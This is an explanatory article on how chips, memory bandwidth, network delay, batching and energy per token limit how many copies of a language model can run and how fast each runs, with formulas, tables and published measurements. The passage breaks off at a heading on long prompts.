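# How energy and hardware limit the number and speed of running AI models

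## How running a language model uses chips and energy

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. A company that has trained one can run many copies of it at once, each handling a separate stream of work, such as one conversation or one agent writing a program. With a fixed number of chips and a fixed supply of electricity, the company can run many copies at a moderate speed or fewer copies at a higher speed. How much speed it gains by running fewer copies depends on what the chips do each time a copy produces a little more text.

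Forecasts of AI progress depend on both how many copies of a model can run and how fast each copy runs. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the number of copies determines how many lines of work can proceed in parallel, while the speed of each copy determines how long it takes to finish a long series of steps that each need the previous step's result.

### Tokens, weights and the two phases of a request

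Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Models that reason before they answer also produce tokens that the user never sees, so a short reply can take a lot of computation.

A model consists of weights, the numbers set during training. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has 70 billion of them. At 16 bits per weight, they take up 140 gigabytes, according to the online textbook How To Scale Your Model. Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU), has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model must be split across at least two of them. A model instance is one set of weights in the memory of a chip or group of chips, and many copies can run on the same instance.

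A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the chips can process thousands of input tokens in parallel because all of them are available from the start. In decoding, the chips produce the output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Some systems guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses together, which makes decoding partly parallel.

For each token it processes, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process all later tokens. Serving software stores them in the KV cache so that the chips don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

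### One decoding step

To produce a token, the chips running a copy of Llama 3 70B first have to read the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor. They have to read the weights again at every step because the processor's on-chip cache is too small to hold them. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a GPU's cache holds about 50 megabytes, while each of the 80 layers in a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 1.75 gigabytes. Reading all the weights once takes about 6.7 milliseconds on eight H100s, according to *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

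The chips must also read the copy's KV cache. For this model, the cache takes up 324 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per value, so a copy that has processed 8,192 tokens has a cache of about 2.7 gigabytes.

The arithmetic then takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations in all. A single H100 can do them in well under a millisecond.

Finally, chips that share a model must exchange results. Each holds only a slice of every layer, so they must add up their partial answers before the next step can begin. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer when many GPUs share a standard model, or 320 for one token of Llama 3 70B. Each causes a delay of only microseconds, but they happen one after another. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Epoch AI's plain-language version of Erdil's paper, explains that even a single-byte exchange has this delay, so sending less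 data does not eliminate it. This delay, called network latency, is why adding chips eventually stops making a model faster, and Erdil's formulas for the fastest possible speed depend on it.

In practice, the chips do this layer by layer, and reading from memory largely overlaps with the arithmetic. The step produces one new token, its keys and values go into the cache, and the next step begins.

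### What copies can share and what they cannot

Reading 140 gigabytes to produce three quarters of a word is wasteful in time and even more so in energy. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 11.68 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit that an H100 reads from HBM and 0.52 picojoules for each arithmetic operation. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 187 picojoules, and using it for one token takes about 1. For the older A100, the figures in *TokenJoule* (2026) are 105 picojoules per byte and 0.70 per operation, so fetching a weight takes 150 times as much energy as using it for one token.

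Batching lets copies share the work of reading the weights. All copies on a model instance use the same weights, so the chips can fetch each weight once and use it for every copy before moving on. The batch size is the number of copies that advance together. For Llama 3 70B, reading the weights once takes about 13 joules, based on the H100 figures. A copy running alone uses all of that energy for each token, while in a batch of 128 each copy's share is about 0.1 joules.

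Batching also adds little time at first, because the arithmetic units have spare capacity while the memory delivers weights, and additional copies use it. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, at 240 copies Google's TPU v5e chip spends as long on arithmetic as on reading memory, if only the weights are counted. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer, and each additional copy slows down the rest.

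In addition to the shared weights, each copy needs its own KV cache, which records the text that the copy has read and written, so copies working on different texts can't share one. Doubling the number of copies therefore doubles the amount of cache that the chips must store and read at every step. In an example from the textbook, a model with 30 billion parameters runs on 16 TPU v5e chips, and each copy has 8,192 tokens of text in its cache. With four copies, a step takes at least 2.5 milliseconds, so each copy can produce up to 400 tokens a second, or 1,600 in total. With 256 copies, a step takes 21 milliseconds, about 16 of which go to reading caches. Each copy then produces about 48 tokens a second, and the whole batch about 12,000.

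With long texts, most of the memory energy goes to reading each copy's cache, which batching cannot spread across copies. If Llama 3 70B runs with 8-bit numbers, its weights take up 70 gigabytes, which all the copies in a batch share. Each copy with 32,000 tokens of text also needs its own 5.3 gigabytes of cache, so 240 copies need 1.3 terabytes. On the H100 figures, reading one copy's cache takes about half a joule per token at any batch size, while its share of the energy for reading the weights is about 0.03 joules in a batch of 240.

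Copies that start with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, are a partial exception. Their cache entries for that text are identical, so serving software can compute and store them once.

Model designers can do more than operators to reduce the memory the cache needs. The textbook gives the example of Llama 2 13B, an older model, running on eight TPU v5e chips. About 16 copies with full caches fit in memory, and together they could produce at most 788 tokens a second. If groups of the model's attention heads (the parts that draw on earlier text) share their keys and values, the cache shrinks to a fifth of its size. Then 64 copies fit, and the maximum rises to 3,757 tokens a second on the same chips, with each copy running slightly faster. These figures are theoretical maximums and don't account for any loss of quality, which the textbook describes as small. Later Llama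 models adopted the change.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the memory still has to hold every expert. The chip also reads fewer weights from memory, but this saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different copies need different experts. If each token uses an eighth of the experts at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 32 copies needs nearly 99% of them.

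Each expert in such a model serves only an eighth of the copies, so it takes eight times as many copies to keep the arithmetic units busy. In *Reiner Pope*, a 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, arrives by this reasoning at batches of 2,000 or more. He estimates that serving users without batching could cost up to a thousand times as much. He compares the process to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds with whatever requests are ready. A chip needs roughly that long to read its entire memory once, and a longer interval would only let it read the same data twice. At this interval, each copy produces 50 tokens a second.

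### From watts to copies

Reading and arithmetic account for only part of the electricity a chip uses. A chip draws static power whether or not it is doing anything, and dynamic power in proportion to its activity. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU that uses only 60% of its computing units during a job. The GPU draws full static power throughout, even though 40% of its units do no work. Low utilisation, meaning that only a small share of a chip's capacity does useful work, therefore increases the energy used per token, even though the chip's total power draw may fall.

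Static power is a significant part of a chip's consumption. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured Nvidia GPUs at about 20% of their rated power when idle, 50–60% during decoding and 75–100% during prefill, and found higher idle shares on several specialised chips. Keeping a model running for very few users takes even more power than idling. Using published measurements, Chen and colleagues estimate that an H100 draws about 300 watts when it serves a single copy and 600 watts when it serves 128, though each of the 128 runs somewhat slower.

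All of this comes together in one number, the energy per token, and a simple identity links that number to copies and speed. Power is energy per second. Dividing it by the energy per token gives tokens per second for the whole system, which is its throughput. Throughput is also the number of copies multiplied by the serial speed, the tokens per second that a single copy produces:

power ÷ energy per token = throughput = copies × serial speed

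At 0.4 joules per token, 1 megawatt of power for GPUs alone, excluding cooling and other building loads, would produce 2.5 million tokens a second, enough for 50,000 copies running at 50 tokens a second each. This energy per token is about the lowest that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, on reasoning problems.

Now suppose the operator wants each copy to run four times faster, at 200 tokens a second, and that the smaller batches and additional chips this requires quadruple the energy per token to 1.6 joules. Throughput falls to 625,000 tokens a second, enough for about 3,100 copies. That is one-sixteenth of the original number, because each copy generates four times as many tokens a second and each token uses four times as much energy. If the energy per token had not increased, 12,500 copies could still run.

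The fourfold penalty is an assumption, and the real penalty varies with the model, the chip and the starting point. Prices suggest that some penalty exists. Patel mentions fast modes of commercial coding assistants that deliver tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. But prices reflect demand and profit margins as well as cost, so they are weak evidence about energy use.

### What money buys

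A company that wants to run more copies of a model can buy more chips and more power. *GPU-to-Grid* (Liang, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that each additional copy adds power use and throughput in roughly equal proportion, so the energy per token stays about the same. The time between one token and the next also stays the same.

A company may not be able to lower the energy used per token simply by spending more, because efficiency depends on how the model, software, chip, memory, network and workload fit together. Chen and colleagues offer some support for this claim. In their calculation, the number of tokens an H100 produces per joule varies by a factor of 40 with the length of text the operator sets it up to handle. Longer texts leave room for fewer caches, which reduces throughput much more than power. Sending short and long requests to separate groups of GPUs improves efficiency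 by a factor of about 2.5, while replacing the H100s with Nvidia's newer B200s improves it by a factor of about 1.7.

That evidence warrants some caution. Chen and colleagues ran no new experiments, and their B200 figures are projections with an uncertainty of about 20%. The factor of 40 is not all waste, because some tasks need 128,000 tokens of text and cannot be done with 2,000. Money also makes some difference to efficiency, since a company can buy the 1.7-fold gain and pay engineers to design better caches and routing.

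Better hardware lowers the energy per token only where the old hardware was the bottleneck. Chung and colleagues found a case where it was not, in models that take images and video as input. The CPUs that prepare the images could not keep up, so the GPUs were partly idle, and faster GPUs would only have been idle more. If such cases are rare, energy per token should fall fairly reliably as companies buy newer equipment, and this limit matters little in practice. If they are common, two companies with the same budget and the same chips could end up running very different numbers of copies of a model.

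## How fast one model can run: Llama 3 on H100 GPUs

A company can speed up each copy of a model by running fewer copies at once or by splitting the model over more chips, but both methods have limits. In 2025, Erdil of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calculated the fastest serial speed possible at each cost per token, given a model's design and a GPU's specifications.

Erdil started from a puzzle about splitting a model across GPUs. In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, another AI researcher, pointed out that a large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, can be split along three dimensions at once. Halving it along each dimension takes eight times as many GPUs, but each GPU then has to read and send only a quarter as much data. The model runs four times as fast and uses only twice the GPU time per token. If companies could repeat this indefinitely, they would already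 be selling much faster models.

### One GPU

When a model fits on one GPU and the texts are short, two things take up time at each step: reading the weights and doing the arithmetic. They overlap, so the step lasts as long as the slower of the two:

time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the number of operations the GPU can do per second. The 2 stands for the two operations per weight.

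Reading the weights from memory takes the same time at any batch size, while the time for arithmetic grows in proportion to batch size. The two times are equal at the critical batch size, b = p × C ÷ 2B, where p is the number of bytes per weight, C is the number of operations the chip can do per second, and B is the number of bytes it can read per second. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 terabytes a second, so with two bytes per weight its critical batch size is about 295. The number of weights, N, cancels out, so the critical batch size is the same for small and large models.

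Llama 3 8B has 16 gigabytes of weights, which an H100 can read in 4.8 milliseconds. A single copy can therefore produce about 209 tokens a second, but it leaves the arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. With 295 copies, each still produces 209 tokens a second, and the GPU produces nearly 62,000 in total. With 590 copies, the total stays the same and each copy runs at half the speed, so it would be better to run the extra copies on a second GPU.

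The critical batch size varies between chips. Akash Network, a cloud computing marketplace, uses the same arithmetic to calculate 153 for Nvidia's older A100, 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200. Switching to 8-bit weights barely changes the critical batch size, because the GPU reads half as many bytes but also does arithmetic about twice as fast.

Long inputs reduce the number of copies a system can run before it reaches its arithmetic limit. Serving software often uses the spare arithmetic capacity during decoding to process the input of new requests, and longer inputs use up that capacity sooner. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that a 72-GPU system running the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 reaches the limit at about 870 copies if each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but at only 130 if each has 25,000.

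Whatever the batch size, a copy cannot generate a token in less time than it takes to read the weights. Even if Llama 3 70B fitted in the memory of one H100, reading its weights would take 42 milliseconds, which would limit each copy to 24 tokens a second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that no single newer device with HBM can exceed a few tens of tokens a second for a 16-bit model of this size. Running a copy faster requires several GPUs to read different parts of the weights at the same time.

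### More GPUs

If n GPUs share a model, each reads only 1/n of the weights, but every exchange of partial results adds network latency. Erdil's simple version assumes that the GPUs taking part in an exchange pass their results around a ring. With R GPUs in the ring, this takes 2 × (R − 1) hops of about one microsecond each. An efficient split cuts each weight matrix along both its rows and its columns, so only about √n GPUs take part in any one exchange. The time per token is then:

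layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√n − 1) + p × N ÷ (n × B)

For Llama 3 70B, with its 320 exchanges per token, the formula gives these results at the H100's full rated bandwidth:

| GPUs | Reading weights (ms) | Network delay (ms) | Tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 156 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 221 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 236 |
| 104 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 159 |

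An instance runs fastest on about 26 GPUs, regardless of cost, but going from 16 to 26 GPUs adds only 7% to its speed. With 104 GPUs, it runs no faster than with eight, and each token takes about thirteen times as much GPU time at the same batch size.

The best number of GPUs depends on the ratio between the time a single GPU would need to read all the weights (here 42 milliseconds) and the total delay of one hop for every exchange (0.32 milliseconds). The ratio is 131, and raising it to the power of two thirds gives 26. The best number is therefore higher for larger models and lower for slower networks or models with more layers.

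The figure for 104 GPUs is probably too pessimistic, because an operator using that many would replace the ring with a branching tree, whose delay grows more slowly. But speed also peaks with a tree. Erdil's full calculation, which uses a tree and realistic delays, finds that an 8-bit version of this model runs fastest on 24 GPUs.

### Size, depth and width

Erdil's simple formula gives the following maximum speeds on H100s for short texts and 16-bit weights:

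| Model | GPUs needed | Shortest time per token (ms) | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 1.0 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 4.3 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 6.8 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 11.6 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 17.9 | 56 |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are OpenAI models, and PaLM is Google's. For GPT-4, Erdil relied on an outside description of its design from 2023.

For large models, the shortest possible time per token is approximately:

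3 × (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per hop)^(2/3) × (p × N ÷ B)^(1/3)

Halving the network delay reduces the time by about 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth reduces it by only about 21%. In 2024, Groq's chips, which keep weights in on-chip memory, had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best providers using Nvidia GPUs. This fits the cube-root relationship between bandwidth and speed, which gives a speedup of about 2.9 times.

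Adding layers to a model slows it more than making its layers wider. Doubling the number of weights by doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token, while doubling it by widening the layers adds only 26%. More GPUs can share a wider layer, but layers must run one after another, and each additional layer requires its own exchanges between GPUs. Nvidia advises model designers to prefer width for much the same reason, though only as far as quality allows, because depth contributes to what a model can represent.

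In practice, designers make larger models both deeper and wider. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known series of models, the formula implies that the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. A model with a hundred times as many weights would take ten times as long per token.

This rule fits the available data well. Google's best times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, because the simple formula omits several things that slow down large models, which seem to cancel out.

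### What the full calculation adds

The simple formula greatly underestimates the GPU time needed to run at maximum speed. It implies only about three times the minimum GPU time per token, because it assumes that the network can carry any amount of data once an exchange has started. In fact, the data in each exchange grow with the batch size, since every copy has its own intermediate results. For a model 10,000 numbers wide and a batch of 100 copies per GPU, sending the data takes about 16 microseconds per exchange. To run fast, an operator therefore has to use batches well below the critical size, so each reading of the weights serves fewer copies.

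Erdil's full version also takes its delay figures from Nvidia's communication software. Starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, each additional GPU in the same server adds 1.2 microseconds, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds. Launching each piece of work on a GPU takes another 4 microseconds. With these figures, the fixed delays for Llama 3 70B on one eight-GPU server come to about 4.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.2 milliseconds in the simple version.

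For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation counts only the weights that a batch uses. It also lets GPUs hold whole experts instead of slices of every matrix. This reduces network traffic considerably, because each copy's data has to go only to the GPUs that hold the experts it uses.

The next table shows each model at its fastest possible setting and at the setting that offers the best value to a customer who cares a lot about speed. Erdil assumed that the value of a token rises with the third or fourth power of its speed, because this fitted the prices and speeds on offer in 2024. Both settings include speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead.

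| Model | Fastest: tokens per second | Fastest: GPUs | Best value: tokens per second | Best value: GPUs | Best value: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (8-bit) | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (8-bit) | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (16-bit) | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 |
| GPT-4 (16-bit) | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 |

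Running DeepSeek-V3 at its fastest setting instead of its best-value setting makes each copy less than twice as fast but takes about 35 times as much GPU time per token. At the best-value setting, 54 GPUs run 247 copies, and each GPU produces about 530 tokens a second. At the fastest setting, 14 GPUs run a single copy, and each GPU produces about 15 tokens a second. This is an extreme comparison, since an operator could presumably add a few copies to the fastest setting without losing much speed.

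Newer hardware raises the limit slowly. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights and no speculative decoding, the maximum is 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. The number of GPUs needed to reach that maximum falls more sharply, from 102 to 32 to 24.

Lower precision makes the model faster and cheaper to run. At the best-value setting, going from 16-bit to 8-bit to 4-bit weights raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from 83 to 99 to 122 tokens a second. The cost per million tokens falls from $0.70 to $0.37 to $0.23, assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The gain comes from changing the model rather than buying more hardware, and the calculation doesn't account for any loss of quality.

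Long texts set a minimum cost per token, however slowly the model runs. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of text, each copy has a KV cache of 36 gigabytes, so once more than seven copies run together, the GPUs spend longer reading caches than weights. Reading a copy's cache costs at least $6.06 per million tokens at any batch size. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. It should therefore be about six times cheaper to run slowly on such texts, though it does more arithmetic in exchange.

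In 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia GPUs, Fireworks, served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens a second and the 70B model at about 150. Both speeds are below the simple formula's maximums of 966 and 234. For the 70B model, the full calculation gave no setting that matched the leading provider on both speed and price, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the provider must have been guessing ahead, which brings the calculation into line with the data. That is plausible, but Erdil also mentions that providers may have had faster communication software than the calculation assumes.

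### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to draft several tokens, which the large model checks at once. Checking works like prefill, so the GPUs read the weights once and do one round of network exchanges for several tokens, instead of repeating both for each token.

In theory, the method does not change what the large model would write. For each drafted token, the software compares the two models' probabilities. If the large model's is at least as high as the small model's, the software keeps the token. If the small model gave it a probability of 50% and the large model 30%, the software keeps it 60% of the time. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement for the rejected token in a way that exactly corrects for the small model's bias. In practice, rounding differences can change the output slightly.

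The gain depends on how often the software accepts a drafted token and how much faster the small model is. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70–90% for pairs of Llama models and used 80% as a typical value. At that rate, drafting four tokens at a time yields about three usable tokens per check. The square-root rule implies that Llama 3 8B takes about a third as long per token as the 70B model, so drafting uses up much of the time saved and the speed rises by only about 25%. The 8B model takes about a seventh as long per token as the 405B model, so the speed nearly doubles.

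Erdil's full calculation gives similar results. Speculative decoding speeds up Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens a second and Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71, at about the same cost per token.

The technique relies on idle arithmetic capacity, so it helps less when many copies already use that capacity. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Speculative Decoding*, using H100s and vLLM, a widely used serving program. For Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, one version of the technique made generation 1.73 times as fast for a single copy but only 1.21 times as fast for a batch of 128. Checking drafted tokens with the large model took most of the time, and some of that time went to tokens that were then rejected. Combining several drafting methods and using the best one at each point could in principle make generation up to 4.9 times as fast, well above what current methods achieve.

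*Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) derives a theoretical limit on the speed-up from speculative decoding. The limit depends on how many tokens the system can check in parallel and how unpredictable the text is. A small model can often guess the next token in a routine program, but less often in an original argument.

Speculative decoding probably saves energy as well as time when the batch is small. Fetching a weight takes far more energy than using it, so checking a few tokens that turn out to be wrong takes little energy compared with reading the weights again. This advantage shrinks with large batches, and the energy used to check rejected tokens becomes significant.

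### Measurements and later limit studies

Several later studies tested whether network delay limits speed. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on a supercomputer with four A100s per server, using batches of 8 or 32 requests and between 4 and 32 GPUs. Beyond 16 GPUs, the time to finish a batch stayed almost constant or rose. In one breakdown, communication took about 1.6 times as long on 16 GPUs as on 8, which cancelled out the time saved on computation.

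Erdil calculated that an A100 instance runs fastest on 32 GPUs. This experiment reached its limit with fewer GPUs, though it used different batch sizes and weight precision. Singhania and colleagues wrote a better exchange method that made the 405B model up to 1.72 times as fast on the same hardware.

In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on a single server of H200s, where links between GPUs are much faster. The software merged the model's whole calculation into one program, which removes the delay of launching each piece separately. One GPU took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight GPUs took 1.43, so eight times the hardware gave less than twice the speed. Exchanges between GPUs took up 30% of the time on eight GPUs. For much of that time, the GPUs were waiting for signals that the others' data was ready or that the others had finished reading, rather than moving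 data.

Taneja and colleagues raised the speed by another 18.6%, to roughly 830 tokens a second, by removing most of this waiting. Even the original speed was above the limit given by Erdil's full calculation. For a model with 32 layers on eight GPUs, the fixed delays in that calculation alone add up to about 1.7 milliseconds per token, but Taneja and colleagues originally measured a total of only 1.43 milliseconds. This makes it more likely that good communication software, as well as speculative decoding, explains why providers in 2024 exceeded the calculated limit.

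The best number of GPUs therefore depends on the hardware. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study by Nvidia's research department, assumes that each chip has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and that exchanges among more than 16 chips take only 1.5 microseconds, which special low-latency hardware can achieve. Under these assumptions, Llama 3 70B reaches 486 tokens a second on 8 chips, about 1,200 on 32 and about 2,100 on 128. Speed keeps rising up to 128 chips, instead of peaking at around 26 as Erdil found.

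Network delay still limits the gain. On 128 chips, exchanges between chips take about 0.36 of the 0.49 milliseconds per token, so each further increase in memory speed would help less. Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens a second will require smaller models, shorter texts or ways to generate more tokens in parallel.

For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips and texts of 4,000 tokens, lowering the speed slightly, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second, is estimated to raise throughput per watt nearly 30-fold, because many copies can then share each reading of the weights. The gain is much smaller for long texts, because reading each copy's cache takes up more of the time.

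Current GPUs run far below these limits. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs public benchmarks of AI chips, examines GLM-5, a large mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai. At 4-bit precision, a server with eight B200s has enough memory bandwidth for 3,047 tokens a second. At 8-bit precision, the limit would be about half that. The fastest software, TileRT, reached 494 tokens a second at 8 bits with short texts, and it can run only one copy per server. Standard software reached 136 at the same precision. TileRT is faster because it keeps one program running on the GPUs throughout decoding, but engineers have to adapt it to each new model, and so far it supports only a few.

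Benchmarks of the same family of models show that throughput falls further as each copy runs faster. In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200*, raising the speed of each copy from 30 to 100 tokens a second lowers throughput per GPU from 3,641 to 1,527 tokens a second. The number of copies is throughput divided by speed, so the same GPUs can run about one-eighth as many. In another configuration, SemiAnalysis found that going from 25 to 260 tokens a second reduced throughput about 30-fold, which leaves roughly one copy for every 300 that could run at the slower speed.

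Epoch AI fitted one of its later calculations to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5. Before the fit, the calculation overestimated performance by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, the GPUs used 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and every step had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds. That delay would limit a copy to 200 steps a second, however fast the memory, although speculative decoding can produce several tokens per step. The delay is an average over many set-ups, and the TileRT results show that specialised software can do much better.

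### GPU time and energy

Erdil's calculation counts GPU-seconds, which don't directly measure energy. A GPU waiting for the network draws less power than a busy one, though never less than its static power, so tripling the GPU time per token may increase the energy per token less than threefold. Davies and colleagues estimate throughput per watt, but mainly from the chips' rated power, so the measured gain could differ from their 30-fold estimate.

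Speed also depends on the hardware. The H100 came out in 2022, and Erdil assumes servers of eight GPUs, with much slower links between servers. Nvidia has since connected 72 GPUs with fast links, so an operator can spread a model over more chips before the slower network limits its speed. The energy any of these systems uses at a given speed has to be measured.

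## Joules per token measured on 46 models

In January 2026, Chung and colleagues, who run the ML.ENERGY Initiative at the University of Michigan, published energy measurements for 46 generative models. They ran seven tasks in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs, varying the batch size, the number of GPUs and the numerical precision. Three tasks use only text: conversation, code completion, and graduate-level science questions that the models answer after reasoning. The other four involve images or video. Generating one video took 26,000 to 1.16 million joules, 10 to 100 times as much as generating an image.

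The language models ran on vLLM, a program for serving models. Energy per token is the energy the GPUs used while the batch was full, divided by the number of tokens generated in that time. This excludes the beginning and end of each run, when the batch was partly empty. The results therefore describe busy servers, and a company whose GPUs sit idle for half the night would use more energy per token.

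The measurements also cover only the GPUs, which account for 50–70% of a data centre's power. Including everything else would multiply the figures by roughly 1.4 to 2. Counting more components can also change which hardware appears more efficient. Yang and Armour tested 86 models on six kinds of hardware in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). One was the GB10, a small desktop chip from Nvidia, which used 39% less energy than a workstation GPU when they counted only its GPU section, but 3% more when they counted the whole chip package and its memory.

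### Batch size

In Chung and colleagues' measurements, larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. The gain levels off once the GPU is busy. Qwen 3 Coder 30B, a mixture-of-experts model for programming, nearly reached that point with a batch of about 512 copies on one B200. The energy per token of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in the memory of eight B200s. Larger batches also lengthen the delay between tokens and raise the power draw, though power rises less than throughput.

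The gain is much bigger for an operator who starts with a single copy. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured these energies per output token on one H100, using school mathematics problems and 16-bit weights:

| Model | 1 copy (J) | 16 copies (J) | 64 copies (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 3 30B (mixture of experts) | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
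| Qwen 3 32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The gain would have been 64-fold if 64 copies together had used no more energy than one. The three dense models, which use all their weights for every token, came fairly close, with gains of 43 to 47 times. Most of the gain comes from the first 16 copies. Going from 16 to 64 reduces energy per token only about threefold, which is in line with what Chung and colleagues found.

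A nearly empty server wastes energy because its output falls much more than its power draw. Yang and Armour served seven configurations on eight H100s with one request at a time. Throughput was 11 times lower than under full load, but power was only 1.5 times lower, so each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, estimated that for single requests with short prompts and short answers, a median of 79% of the energy was what the GPU would have drawn anyway while idle with a model loaded.

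Mixture-of-experts models depend on batching more than dense models do. In Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token, took 22.5 joules per token for a single request. Llama 3.2 1B, a dense model with about as many active parameters, took 2.4 joules. Choosing experts and running many small pieces of work probably left the GPU idle some of the time. In a batch of 16 requests, OLMoE's energy per token fell by a factor of 12.6.

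At very large batches, energy per token depends more on the number of active parameters. Chung and colleagues compared each model's most efficient configuration on B200s and found that the dense Qwen 3 32B used 3.6 times as much energy per token as Qwen 3 30B, which has 3 billion active parameters. In Verma's batches of 64, it used only 1.4 times as much, probably because 64 copies together use almost all of the 30B model's experts. Total size also matters. Qwen 3 235B used more energy per token than the dense 32B model, even though it has only 22 billion active parameters, because its weights take up several GPUs.

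### Reasoning and long answers

Qwen 3 32B can answer directly or reason first. Chung and colleagues measured it both ways on a single B200:

| | Conversation, no reasoning | Science problems, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Average tokens per answer | 627 | 7,035 |
| Joules per token with 128 copies | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Joules per token at the largest batch | 0.151 | 0.312 |
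| Joules per answer | 95 | 2,192 |

The energy used by an answer is its number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token, and reasoning increases both. The reasoning answers are 11.2 times as long, and each of their tokens takes 2.1 times as much energy.

The factor of 2.1 has two parts. A longer answer has a larger KV cache to read, so each token takes 1.5 times as much energy even when both tasks run with 128 copies. The larger caches also take up more of the GPU's memory, so only a quarter as many copies fit, and the smaller batch raises the energy per token by another factor of about 1.4. Multiplying 11.2 by 1.5 and 1.4 gives roughly 23, the ratio of 2,192 to 95 joules. With 1 megawatt for GPUs alone, a company could produce about 10,500 of the conversational answers each second, or 460 of the reasoned ones.

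Across all the models in the study, the reasoning task took 25 times as much energy per answer as conversation. Some of that gap exists because a hard science problem needs a longer answer than a casual remark. Yang and Armour gave models the same questions with reasoning on and off. In 44 such comparisons, reasoning increased energy by a factor of 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. The score fell in eight of the 44, at least partly because answers reached the length limit.

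The extra energy improves accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Vellaisamy and colleagues raised the reasoning limit of Qwen 3 8B, running on an H100, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 26% to 69%, and energy use grew by a factor of 7.4. On school science questions, accuracy rose only from 90% to 94%, and energy use grew by a factor of 4.3.

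Tokens late in a long answer take more energy than early ones. Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens and found that the last 8,000 took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000. By then, the caches had filled the memory and the server was running only 19–37% as many copies as at the start, but the GPUs still drew 78–94% of their initial power. Doubling the length of a very long answer therefore more than doubles the energy it takes.

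### Long prompts

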